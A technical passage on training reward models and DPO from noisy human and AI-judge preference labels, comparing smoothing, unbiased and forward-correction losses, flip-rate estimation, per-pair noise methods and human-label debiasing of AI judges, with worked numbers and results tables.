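The first three columns differ by constants. Smoothing subtracts ε from the plain pull, and the unbiased loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third when ε = 0.2. The pull under smoothing therefore reaches zero at a margin of log 4 (about 1.39), where the model gives the observed label a probability of 80%.

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the model learns faster with the unbiased loss because that loss has larger gradients. These move the model further in the wrong direction when a label is flipped, but most labels are correct, and on those the model moves further in the right direction.

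Forward correction's pull instead peaks at one third when the margin is about −0.69, then fades as the model contradicts the label more strongly. At a margin of −5, the label has almost no effect because the loss treats it as almost certainly flipped. This protects a good model from wrong labels, but it also means that correct labels do little to fix a model's strong errors. DPO is fairly safe from this problem at the start of training, because the model is identical to its frozen copy and all margins are zero. A reward model that starts with large margins in the wrong direction is at greater risk, and training it briefly with the plain loss first would give it a better starting point.

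### The missing lower bound

As the margin u grows, l(u) falls towards zero, but −εu/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 30, the unbiased loss is −10. At this error rate, the loss falls by at least 1/3 for each unit increase in the margin, so a model can always reduce it by raising the margin on a comparison it already ranks correctly.

When a kind of pair has many labels in both directions, the opposing labels balance and the average loss is minimised at a finite score difference. With few labels, there is often no such minimum. Suppose a kind of pair has ten labels, A is truly preferred 90% of the time, and the flip rate ε is 0.2. If the share q of labels favouring A is 0.8 or more, (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) is at least 1 and no finite score difference is optimal. This happens about half the time.

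Forward correction has no finite optimum in these cases either, but its loss cannot fall below −log 0.8, or 0.22, and its gradient approaches zero as the reward difference grows. The loss also cannot exceed −log 0.2, or 1.61, so one flipped label can do only limited damage.

The theorem behind robust DPO does not cover margins that grow without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a limit on the model's outputs, which bounds every margin, but the DPO loss does not enforce such a limit. The constant in their error bound also grows exponentially with the limit. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a tool in the TRL training library, notes that DPO usually widens margins by making the rejected response less likely, not by making the preferred one more likely. A constant upward pull on the margin could therefore keep lowering the probability of rejected responses long after the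 model has learned the preference.

The unbiased loss's other weakness is its variance. Its gradients with respect to the score difference have opposite signs for a label of A and a label of B, and they differ by 1/(1 − 2ε), compared with 1 in the plain loss. On an evenly split pair, the gradient's variance is therefore 1/(1 − 2ε)² times that of the plain loss, a factor of 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded. This doesn't move the optimum for a single source, but in a mixture it changes the balance between sources because it multiplies each source's weight by 1 − 2ε.

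Without further weighting, the unbiased loss gives the noisiest source the most influence per label. If people flip 10% of labels and the judge flips 40%, a judge's label moves the model four times as far as a human one, although it carries a sixteenth as much information about a close pair.

Clipping the gradient, which Hugging Face's trainer does by default at a norm of 1.0, limits the size of each update. It doesn't give the loss a lower bound, so margins still drift upwards, but more slowly. Clipping also scales down the whole update, so in a mixed batch, large gradients from a noisy judge shrink the contribution of the human comparisons.

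A penalty on large margins gives the loss a minimum. When ε is 0.2, adding 0.025u² to each loss stops the margin from growing past about 6.7. But the penalty applies at every margin, and on a pair with plenty of labels it lowers the learned preference from 90% to 82%. A more targeted fix is to replace u with the smaller of u and 5 in the term −εu/(1 − 2ε). The term then stops favoring larger margins once the margin reaches 5, and the optimum stays the same for any pair whose true score difference is less than 5.

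### When the model memorises the labels

Even forward correction stops working if training goes on too long. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested it on image classification using the exact flip probabilities, so estimation errors could not explain any failure. Test accuracy peaked early, above that of uncorrected training, and then fell to the same poor level as uncorrected training.

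They attribute the fall to memorisation, which also makes the effect of source weights fade. On a single comparison with ε = 0.2, the forward loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and falls towards 0.22 as the margin grows, whether or not the label is correct. A large network can therefore keep lowering its loss by fitting the wrong labels too. Feng and colleagues left the unbiased loss out of their main analysis because its negative weights make training unstable.

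Smoothing limits this damage because it stops increasing the margin on each comparison at 1.39. The model still fits flipped labels, but less confidently. For the noise-corrected losses, the best protection is to train for one or two passes and stop when performance on the human validation set stops improving.

### What the experiments found

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on IMDb film reviews. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens of a review and asked for a positive continuation. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they knew which response in each pair was better. They trained on 10,000 comparisons after flipping 40% of the labels.

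They also trained reward models on the flipped labels, then used those models to train the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Luo and colleagues later ran a harder test with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels, gave both losses the true flip rate, and averaged the results of three runs. They measured the win rate against a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels, using a reward model to score responses to 2,000 prompts.

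| Test | Plain | Smoothed | Unbiased | Plain, unflipped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, DPO, 40% flipped (mean reward) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, reward model and PPO, 40% flipped (mean reward) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| UltraFeedback, 10% flipped (win rate) | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% flipped (win rate) | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
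| UltraFeedback, 30% flipped (win rate) | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The unbiased loss performed best every time, but on UltraFeedback it recovered only about 85% of the drop in win rate at the lowest noise level and about a third at the highest. One likely reason is that the original labels also contain errors. If 10% of them were already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would raise the error rate to 26%, and a loss that assumed 20% would correct too little.

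Smoothing did worse than the plain loss in every DPO test, as the optima suggest. It helped only in the PPO version, perhaps because it keeps scores small, leaving fewer exaggerated scores for reinforcement learning to exploit.

Some of the unbiased loss's advantage may come from its larger margins. In Luo and colleagues' test, plain DPO and the methods with a fixed flip rate all scored between 29.3% and 30.4% after one pass over the data, and clear differences appeared only after the second. Comparing the unbiased loss with plain DPO trained for longer, or with a different β, would help to show how much of the advantage comes from the margins.

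Chowdhury and colleagues also used real dialogue preferences, but did not know their flip rate. They tried four values and got the best accuracy with ε = 0.1. For Llama-2-7B, plain DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, smoothing by 39.2% and the unbiased loss by 51.2%. They chose ε using the unbiased loss on part of the test set, then used the same value for smoothing, so the comparison somewhat favours their unbiased loss.

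Forward correction has been tested less on preferences. Luo and colleagues included an equivalent likelihood in simulations with linear scores, where they could compare the learned parameters with the true ones. Averaged over flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, the relative error was 0.632 for the plain loss, 0.406 for the unbiased loss and 0.385 for forward correction. The angle between the learned and true parameters was nearly the same for all three, at 0.383, 0.383 and 0.374. Correction improved the size of the scores but barely changed their ranking. Size matters more in a mixture, because scores from two sources have to share one scale.

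### Checking which loss the code uses

Some published formulas for robust DPO (rDPO) are not the unbiased loss. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) print the smoothing formula, with a plus sign and no division by 1 − 2ε, under the name rDPO. In their benchmarks on Llama-3-8B, the method they call rDPO averages 42.0%, slightly higher than DPO's 40.7%. If their code matches the printed formula, this result applies to smoothing rather than to the unbiased loss.

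*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct unbiased loss for ordinary DPO. But its extension to scored segments of a response uses the same loss in both terms, without swapping the responses, so the correction cancels and leaves the plain loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the correct formula and suggests ε between 0.05 and 0.2.

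Software settings can cause the same confusion. According to an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, "label_smoothing" produces conservative DPO by default and the unbiased loss with the "robust" loss type. The current documentation describes the setting only for the robust loss and one other loss type, so anyone updating old code should check what the setting now does.

Evaluating the losses by hand at one point is enough to tell them apart. At u = 2 and ε = 0.2, the plain loss is 0.13, the smoothed loss is 0.53, the forward loss is 0.32, and the unbiased loss is −0.54, the only negative value.

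### Training on a mixed batch

Hugging Face's trainer takes one flip rate for the whole run, and its built-in losses do not include forward correction. A mixture therefore needs a small custom loss function and a field in the dataset that records each label's source. For every comparison in a batch, the function should do the following:

1. Compute the margin u from the model's scores.
2. Look up the source and its flip rate, εH or εA.
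3. Compute the chosen loss with that rate.
4. Multiply the result by the source weight, then average over the batch.

Suppose a human comparison with a flip rate of 0.05 and an AI comparison with a flip rate of 0.2 both have a margin of −2. Their forward losses are 1.85 and 1.30. With the scaled weights of 7.45 and 0.35 from the earlier Gaussian example, they contribute 13.8 and 0.46 to the batch total.

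Using both a flip rate ε and a weight for each source can easily discount the same noise twice. On close pairs, each label's effect on the score difference should be proportional to 1 − 2ε, and some losses already scale it this way.

| Loss | Effect of one label on a close pair | Further weight needed for noise | Human-to-AI ratio at flip rates of 0.16 and 0.205 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 | 1 − 2ε | 1.15 |
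| Smoothed | 1 − 2ε | 1 | 1 |
| Unbiased | 1 / (1 − 2ε) | (1 − 2ε)² | 1.33 |
| Forward | 1 − 2ε | 1 | 1 |

Forward correction already allows for noise, so the source weight should allow only for bias. Multiplying a judge's forward loss by (1 − 2ε)² would give its labels 1/25 of the weight they should have at a flip rate of 0.4. The mistake matters much less when the judge is fairly accurate and the weight mostly limits bias. Developers who found the weight by grid search with the plain loss should repeat the search after changing the loss, because the old weight already allows for noise.

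Forward correction is the best default for a mixed batch. Its loss is bounded, and it gives noisier sources less influence without extra weighting. The unbiased loss has more direct experimental support but needs the (1 − 2ε)² weights and a way to limit large margins.

### Using the judge's probabilities

An AI judge can often report a probability instead of a bare choice. If it gives A a probability t, the natural loss is

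t l(d) + (1 − t) l(−d) = l(d) + (1 − t)d

where d is again the score of A minus the score of B. The optimum is σ(d) = t. The formula resembles smoothing with ε = 1 − t, but here the target differs from pair to pair, so the model can learn a 55% preference on one and 95% on another. Drawing a random label from each probability would give the same optimum on average, with added sampling noise.

The target should be the share of people who would prefer A. A judge can assign a 99% probability to most people preferring A when the actual split is 70 to 30, and training on 0.99 would then exaggerate the preference. Developers should therefore prompt the judge for the expected share and check its answers against human labels. If people prefer A on 79% of the pairs where the judge answers 95%, the target for those pairs should be 0.79.

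Calibration of this kind already accounts for the judge's errors, so soft targets should go into the plain cross-entropy loss with no flip rate. If a developer knows only that random flips have shrunk the probabilities toward 0.5, they can convert each probability t to (t − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, clip the result to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, and use that as the target. Adding forward correction afterwards would correct for the same flips twice.

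### The cost of a wrong flip rate

The proofs assume that the rate is known. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on noisy feedback, needs the true noise rates for its proof that the corrected loss is unbiased. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods relying on estimated rates can be brittle in reward modelling, where the rates are hard to identify.

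The next table keeps the true preference at 90% and the true flip rate at 0.2, and varies the rate that the loss assumes.

| Assumed ε | Unbiased or forward | Score difference | Smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 | 74% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 | 69% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 1.68 | 67% |
| 0.20 | 90% | 2.20 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 | 62% |
| 0.30 | No finite optimum | – | 60% |

Assuming a rate of 0.15 lowers the score difference by about a quarter, while assuming 0.25 raises it by more than three quarters. There is no finite optimum once the assumed rate reaches 1 − q, which is 0.26 here. On a pair where 99% of people agree, the limit is only 0.206, so even a slight overestimate makes the score difference on obvious pairs grow without bound.

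The earlier sample of 300 doubly labelled pairs gave an interval of 0.12 to 0.29 for the judge's flip rate. Setting the rate to 0.12 would still improve on the plain loss, giving 82%, but setting it to 0.29 would leave no finite optimum. A value from the lower half of the interval is therefore safer. Systematic bias and sincere differences between people also cause disagreements that inflate the estimate, which is another reason to choose a low value.

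Correcting labels that are already clean can also increase error. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with no flipped labels, the plain loss had a relative error of 0.162, compared with 0.311 for forward correction and 0.445 for the unbiased loss when both assumed a positive flip rate.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes how to check an estimated error rate by reversing a known share of the labels and estimating again. If the true rate is 0.15, reversing a random 10% of labels should raise it to 0.22. An estimate that hardly changes is unreliable. The check is worse at detecting an estimate that is consistently a little too high, because that estimate would rise by nearly the same amount.

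Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, but noisy validation labels complicate this. Validation accuracy barely changes with ε, because the correction seldom changes which response the model ranks first. The uncorrected validation loss does change, but it is lowest for a model that predicts the noisy labels. With a true preference of 90% and a human flip rate of 0.16, that model predicts 77%, so the search would choose too small a correction. Scoring every candidate with the forward loss, with ε fixed at the human flip rate, gives the best score to a model that predicts 90%.

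## When error rates differ from pair to pair

Correcting with a single flip rate treats a source as equally reliable on every pair. If people or AI judges make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, a constant rate corrects the easy pairs too much and the hard ones too little. Several recent methods estimate a rate for each pair instead. They do well in simulations, but they need either clean labels or strong assumptions about how errors are distributed across pairs.

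### Where the errors fall

Close pairs probably have the most errors. In the memory study described earlier, people repeated slight preferences less consistently than strong ones. But Bradley–Terry already predicts that labels on close pairs will vary, so this inconsistency doesn't show that close pairs have a higher flip rate.

The scaled model is a simple way to describe noise that depends on the margin. If the target preference is σ(d) and a judge picks the better response with probability σ(0.5d), its labels look the same as labels flipped at the rate

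ε(d) = ½ − ½ × [σ(0.5d) − ½] / [σ(d) − ½]

The judge's error rate is about 25% when the responses are nearly tied, 20% at a score difference of 2, 10% at 4 and 5% at 6. Training on the judge's labels with the loss −log σ(0.5u) therefore corrects close pairs more than obvious ones, and it adds only one parameter per source.

Direct evidence on whether people agree less about close pairs is mixed. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared persuasive arguments, and an AI judge rated how far apart the arguments were. Two people agreed 58.4% of the time when the gap was small, 51.5% when it was medium and 58.3% when it was large. The lack of a trend may only mean that the judge's ratings poorly reflect which arguments people find close. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct measure that needs no numerical ratings,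 in which an annotator sees two comparisons and says which preference is stronger.

Differences in error rates between kinds of content are easier to see. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), agreement between AI judges and people on answers to riddles from many language communities ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The direction of the errors can differ too. In a check on legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the AI judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct but accepted only 3% of those they considered incorrect. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the reverse on 50 medical answers, where GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the clinician reference 16 times and stricter once. The human raters approved between 52% and 70% of the answers, so some of this gap depends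 on the choice of rater.

### What a constant rate gets wrong

Suppose half of a judge's pairs are easy and half are hard. On easy pairs, 95% of people prefer the better response and the judge flips 5% of labels. On hard pairs, 70% of people prefer it and the judge flips 35%. The average flip rate is 20%.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True preference for the better response | 95% | 70% |
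| Share of the judge's labels that favour it | 90.5% | 56% |
| Learned with one rate of 20% | No finite optimum | 60% |
| Learned with one rate of 5% | 95% | 57% |
| Learned with rates of 5% and 35% | 95% | 70% |

No single error rate works for both the easy and the hard pairs. With the average rate, the correction for the easy pairs comes to 117.5%, so their scores grow without limit, while the hard pairs recover less than a third of what they lost. Lowering the rate to 5% is safe for the easy pairs but does almost nothing for the hard ones.

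These errors can change what the model prefers as well as how strongly it prefers it. In new simulations, Luo and colleagues made the label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned and true parameters was 0.591 radians for the plain loss and 0.592 for the unbiased loss with one rate, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on correct labels. Forward correction with one rate barely helped, reducing the angle to 0.571.

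### Predicting the flip rate from features

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives each pair its own flip probability. In its noise model, an annotator first forms a preference according to Bradley–Terry, and then some outside factor, such as distraction, may reverse the label. The loss is forward correction with a rate that varies:

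−log[(1 − ε(x))σ(u) + ε(x)σ(−u)], where ε(x) = σ(ω·h(x) + ω₀)

The second formula is a logistic regression on features h(x) of the pair. For these features, Xu and colleagues use the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and implicit rewards. Training starts with a short warm-up on plain DPO, then alternates between updating ω and updating the language model, keeping the other fixed each time.

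All the differences are absolute values, so swapping the responses leaves the flip probability unchanged. FA-DPO can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when one response is much longer, but not that a judge favours the longer one. Learning this bias would require a signed length difference.

The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small language model, on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback.

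| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Unbiased loss, one rate | FA-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO's advantage is large at high noise, and it was similar with Llama-3.1-8B, where FA-DPO reached 78.9% against 65.0% for plain DPO with 40% of labels flipped. But the simulated noise suits the method. Xu and colleagues computed a flip probability from the same kind of features that FA-DPO uses and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8, so the features fully determined which labels were wrong. They made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Before adding the noise, they removed pairs with small score gaps, so the experiment provides little evidence about close pairs.

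The top row is more informative about real data because it uses the full training set with only its original errors. FA-DPO's accuracy there was nearly five points higher than plain DPO's, but its win rate was about the same, at 66.9% against 67.0%.

The method also depends on starting with a good model. In an ablation on another dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was at least 96.8% with the warm-up and at most 85.0% without it. The convergence proof assumes that the preference model is already correct and that no preference is too close to 50%. When two responses are exactly tied, the label is equally likely to favour either one at any flip rate, so it contains no information about ε. Flip rates are therefore hardest to learn on nearly tied pairs, where they are probably highest.

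### Calibrating the rates with clean labels

*CleanRM* (October 2026) uses a small set of clean labels to estimate the rates. It scores single responses, each with a label of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and allows two error rates for every example x:

- μ(x), the chance that a good response gets a 0
- ν(x), the chance that a bad response gets a 1

A network reads the prompt and response and predicts both rates. CleanRM then converts each noisy label r into an estimate of the true one:

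r̂ = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a label of 1 becomes 1.17 and a label of 0 becomes −0.5. Neither value makes sense as a single label, but on average they give the correct label. A good response gets a 1 nine times in ten, so its average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. The average for a bad response is 0.

CleanRM trains this network by comparing the converted labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two examples is the distance between their text embeddings plus the difference between their labels. Training aims to find flip rates that make the converted labels agree with clean labels on similar text. CleanRM matches text and labels together because matching labels alone could give the right overall share of good responses while pairing unrelated examples.

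It is unclear how this step can arrive at nonzero flip rates. A converted label is always at least 1 or at most 0, so with squared error the label loss is lowest when both flip rates are zero. CleanRM rescales the losses within each batch, which may change this, and its identifiability proof uses average labels instead of individual ones. Anyone adapting the method should first check that it recovers known flip rates from simulated data.

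With the rates fixed, CleanRM trains the reward model on the unbiased loss, now with two rates. Writing l₁ and l₀ for the losses on labels of 1 and 0, the corrected loss for an observed 1 is

[(1 − ν)l₁ − μl₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

and for an observed 0 it is

[(1 − μ)l₀ − νl₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

Setting μ = ν = ε gives the single-rate version.

The experiments used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. In each dataset, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped each of the rest with a probability that depended on the score from a reward model trained on clean labels. The table gives R² on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

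| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased loss, one global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, example-level rates | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM (unbiased loss, example-level rates) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |

On HelpSteer, correcting with one global error rate gave about half of CleanRM's improvement over plain training. Meta-Weight-Net also used the clean labels, to learn weights, but did slightly worse than the single global correction. The gains were much smaller on UltraFeedback. CleanRM also looks weaker on mean absolute error, scoring 0.163 on HelpSteer compared with 0.076 for the best competing method (lower is better).

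The unbiased loss beat forward correction here, although forward correction seemed the safer default for comparisons. The type of loss may explain the difference. CleanRM allows squared error, which gives the unbiased loss a minimum, so margins don't grow without limit as they can with −log σ(u).

The CleanRM paper leaves its extension to pairs for future work. The formulas carry over if a label of 1 means "the longer response is better", with −log σ(d) and −log σ(−d) as the two losses and d as the longer response's score minus the shorter one's. The judge described earlier agreed with people on 90% of pairs where they preferred the longer response and 60% of the others. It chose the longer response 65% of the time, while people did so 50% of the time. Correcting with a single flip rate of 25% would turn that 65% into 80%, making the bias worse. Using μ = 0.1 for pairs where people preferred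 the longer response and ν = 0.4 for the others gives (0.65 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 50%, which matches people's rate. Two rates can therefore remove a simple length bias if they are accurate for the pairs in question.

### Filtering without clean labels

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, needs no clean labels because it discards suspicious examples instead of correcting them. It uses optimal transport to match the dataset's labels with the model's predictions on similar text, but matches only a fraction κ of the data. Labels that contradict the predictions for similar examples match poorly, so the method leaves them out. The best κ was about one minus the noise rate, so developers still need a rough estimate of that rate.

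On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 under the noise simulated in its own paper. Dropping labels without comparing texts reached 0.279, and comparing texts without dropping labels reached 0.259, so either part alone gave most of the gain. In CleanRM's experiments, SelectiveRM scored 0.286 on HelpSteer, well above Meta-Weight-Net, even though SelectiveRM had no clean labels.

This kind of filter is dangerous on a pooled dataset. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 human labels and 9,000 from an AI judge with a consistent bias. The model will mostly learn the judge's preferences, and human labels that contradict them will look like noise. With κ = 0.9, the filter could drop all 1,000 human labels. The SelectiveRM paper acknowledges that the method may fail when noise resembles a consistent pattern. Filtering only the AI labels, using a model trained on the human ones, would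 be safer.

### What the labels can identify

If 62% of labels on one kind of pair favour A, the true preference could be 62% with no flips, 70% with a flip rate of 20%, or 90% with a flip rate of 35%. Collecting more labels from the same source would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of these is correct. The CleanRM paper therefore says that example-level flip rates generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone. FA-DPO avoids this problem by assuming a particular formula for the flip rate, but as Luo and colleagues point out, its guarantee holds only if that formula is correct.

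Clean labels help, but two error rates are harder to estimate than one. Suppose 40% of responses in some category are good and the judge approves 58%. The judge could be approving every good response and 30% of bad ones (μ = 0, ν = 0.3), or rejecting 10% of good responses and approving 37% of bad ones (μ = 0.1, ν = 0.37). The simplest solution is to have the judge label the human-labelled examples too, which costs very little, and count its errors in each direction.

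It's also hard to tell whether an individual label is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even with the true scores, and with flipped and correct labels equally likely beforehand, the best possible test misclassifies a label with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 50% on a tie, 12% at a score difference of 2 and 2% at 4.

RW-DPO reduces the weight of labels that the model strongly contradicts and can reverse them. On UltraFeedback with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, it found only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged as wrong were actually correct. Yet it won 53% to 55% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which mixes the losses for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie, won about 54%, even though its corrections were no more likely than random ones to fall on flipped pairs. Both methods also beat plain DPO when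 no flips were added. Much of their advantage may therefore come from regularisation, and a better win rate doesn't prove that a method has identified the incorrect labels.

A judge's stated confidence is not much help in finding unreliable labels either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on the relevance of search results. In about 75% of the cases where a judge changed its choice after the two passages were swapped, its confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, so the change of choice is a better warning sign than the confidence. Disagreement between judges can also be useful, since in CulturalRiddles people disagreed more often on answers that divided the AI judges. But adding judges has limits. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that a majority vote of eight untrained judges did worse than one small judge trained on human preferences.

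### Minority preferences

The more a method lets flip rates vary between pairs, the more easily it can treat sincere disagreement as error. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters agreed that response A was warmer and response B more direct, but three preferred A overall and four preferred B. A method that assumes one true preference would treat the three votes for A as mistakes, although the raters seem to have understood the responses the same way and valued different things.

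CleanRM's illustration of noise has this problem. One response offers practical help and the other empathy, and an annotator who prefers empathy counts as deviating from a "true" preference for practical help. Filters can do more damage. SelectiveRM's developers used an automatic error detector that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, two datasets of human preferences. Setting κ to one minus those rates would discard nearly half of SHP, and many of the discarded labels may be honest minority views.

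For human labels, a low flip rate based on how often people contradict themselves is therefore safer. Flexible correction is easier to justify for the AI judge, because its labels matter only as a substitute for human ones.

### Rates by source and topic

For most mixtures, a small table of flip rates is better than a separate rate for every pair. Two sources and three topics, such as chat, code and medicine, require six rates. Each comparison then uses forward correction with the rate for its source and topic. If a topic contains many obvious and many close pairs, the scaled model can replace the flip rate, with a separate β for each topic.

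Small samples are the main difficulty. With 100 doubly labelled pairs per topic, the standard error of the judge's flip rate is about 0.07. Pulling noisy estimates towards the overall rate makes them more stable. If s is the typical spread of true rates between topics and SE is the standard error, the usual weight on the topic's own estimate is

s² / (s² + SE²)

Suppose the judge's overall error rate is 0.20, its medical estimate is 0.35 with a standard error of 0.10, and s is 0.08. The weight on the medical estimate is 0.39, so the adjusted medical rate is 0.26. For topics with below-average rates, this adjustment raises the estimate, and keeping the lower figure is safer because overcorrection does more harm than undercorrection.

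Developers should choose the groups before looking at the results and add a group only if it improves the forward loss on human validation labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* warns that a judge's overall accuracy can hide its particular preferences, and its accuracy within a topic can hide them too. If the judge favours longer responses in medicine, using a single flip rate for all medical pairs will leave that bias in place or exaggerate it, even if developers measure the rate precisely.

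## Correcting systematic AI bias with human labels

In the earlier length example, people choose the longer response 50% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 65% of the time. Source weights can only move the learned rate between those two figures, and correcting with a single flip rate makes the bias worse. Separate flip rates for longer and shorter responses can fix it, but only if developers already know that length is the problem. A debiased loss subtracts the difference between AI and human labels, measured on pairs that have both, so developers don't need to know what causes the bias.

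### The debiased loss

Take N pairs with only an AI label and n pairs with both an AI and a human label. The debiased loss is

(average AI-label loss on the N pairs) − (average AI-label loss on the n pairs − average human-label loss on the n pairs)

Xia and colleagues use this with the DPO loss and call the method DB-DPO. It works the same way for a reward model.

The identity l(−u) = l(u) + u from the noise-corrected losses simplifies the correction. When the human and AI labels on a pair agree, their losses cancel and the pair contributes nothing. When they disagree, the pair contributes −u, where u is the margin in favour of the person's choice. The correction therefore pushes the reward model towards the human choice with constant strength on every pair where the AI judge chose differently.

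In the running example, where people favour A on 70% of pairs and the judge on 40%, the loss is lowest at

σ(d) = 0.40 + (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.70

The loss is unbiased if developers choose at random which pairs people label. The average AI-label loss then has the same expected value on the n pairs as on the N pairs, so the two cancel and leave the expected loss on human labels. This holds for any AI judge, including one that is always wrong, although the estimate from any single sample can be too high or too low.

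The correction is especially simple for a linear reward model. *Prediction-Powered Inference (2023)*, which introduced the general method, uses the fact that in logistic regression the correction to the gradient doesn't depend on the model's parameters. The correction is a fixed list with one number per feature, which measures how much more strongly the AI labels are associated with that feature than the human labels are. In the length example, the number for length is 15 percentage points, so the fitted model predicts that the longer response is preferred 50% of the time instead of 65%. The method corrects this bias without anyone having to identify it first, provided the model's score can depend on length.

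The correction removes the judge's bias but not the annotators' random errors. If annotators flip 16% of labels, a true preference of 70% appears as 63.6% in the human labels, and the debiased loss will train the reward model toward 63.6%.

### Which pairs people should label

Teams often have people label the hardest pairs, or those on which several AI judges disagree. The judge being corrected probably makes more mistakes on these pairs, so an unweighted correction would be too large for the rest of the data. Weighting each human-labelled pair by one over its probability of selection corrects for this. A pair with a 5% chance of selection gets a weight of 20, and one with a 20% chance gets 5.

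Pham and colleagues call their version for image generators DeDPO. They prove that the remaining error depends on the product of the error in these probabilities and the error in the judge's preferences. If developers draw the sample themselves, they know the probabilities, so the product is zero and the judge's bias doesn't stop the model from converging to the best one available.

Correcting the bias is harder when the human labels come from an existing dataset with different responses. Suppose the judge has a 30-point bias on pairs with a very long response and none on other pairs. These long pairs make up 60% of the AI set but only 20% of the human-labelled set. The average bias is therefore 18 points in the AI set but only 6 in the human-labelled set. Weighting the long pairs in the human-labelled set by 3 (0.6/0.2) and the others by 0.5 (0.4/0.8) brings the estimate back to 18 points.

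These weights are density ratios. For each response in a pair, Xia and colleagues divide the probability that the AI set's generator would produce it by the probability that the human set's generator would, then multiply the two ratios. The prompts must come from the same distribution in both sets. Weighting can't help with kinds of responses that the human set lacks entirely.

The generator of an old dataset is usually unknown, so Xia and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets' responses apart and convert its output into a ratio. They split the prompts in half and score each half with a classifier trained on the other. For DB-DPO, they clip the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 and rescale them to average one. Clipping keeps a few pairs from dominating but limits the adjustment. With clipped weights, the correction in the example above would rise from 6 points to only 8.4.

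In the summarisation test, the fitted weights raised DB-DPO's win rate from 73.99% to 74.59% with one evaluator and from 73.57% to 74.10% with another. Both gains are within the evaluation error of about 1.1 points. Having people label a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs avoids the problem.

### A tunable correction

The debiased loss applies prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions. To estimate an average, PPI takes the mean prediction over the large set and adds the mean of measurement minus prediction over the small, measured set. The idea predates the name PPI, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians know the same formula as the difference estimator.

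PPI can be worse than using the measurements alone if the predictions are poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a setting λ that controls how much the predictions count:

(average human-label loss on the n pairs) + λ × (average AI-label loss on the N pairs − average AI-label loss on the n pairs)

Setting λ = 0 gives training on human labels alone, and λ = 1 gives the debiased loss above. The expected value of the bracket is zero, so any fixed λ leaves the loss unbiased. Changing λ therefore affects only the variance, unlike changing a source weight, which trades bias against variance.

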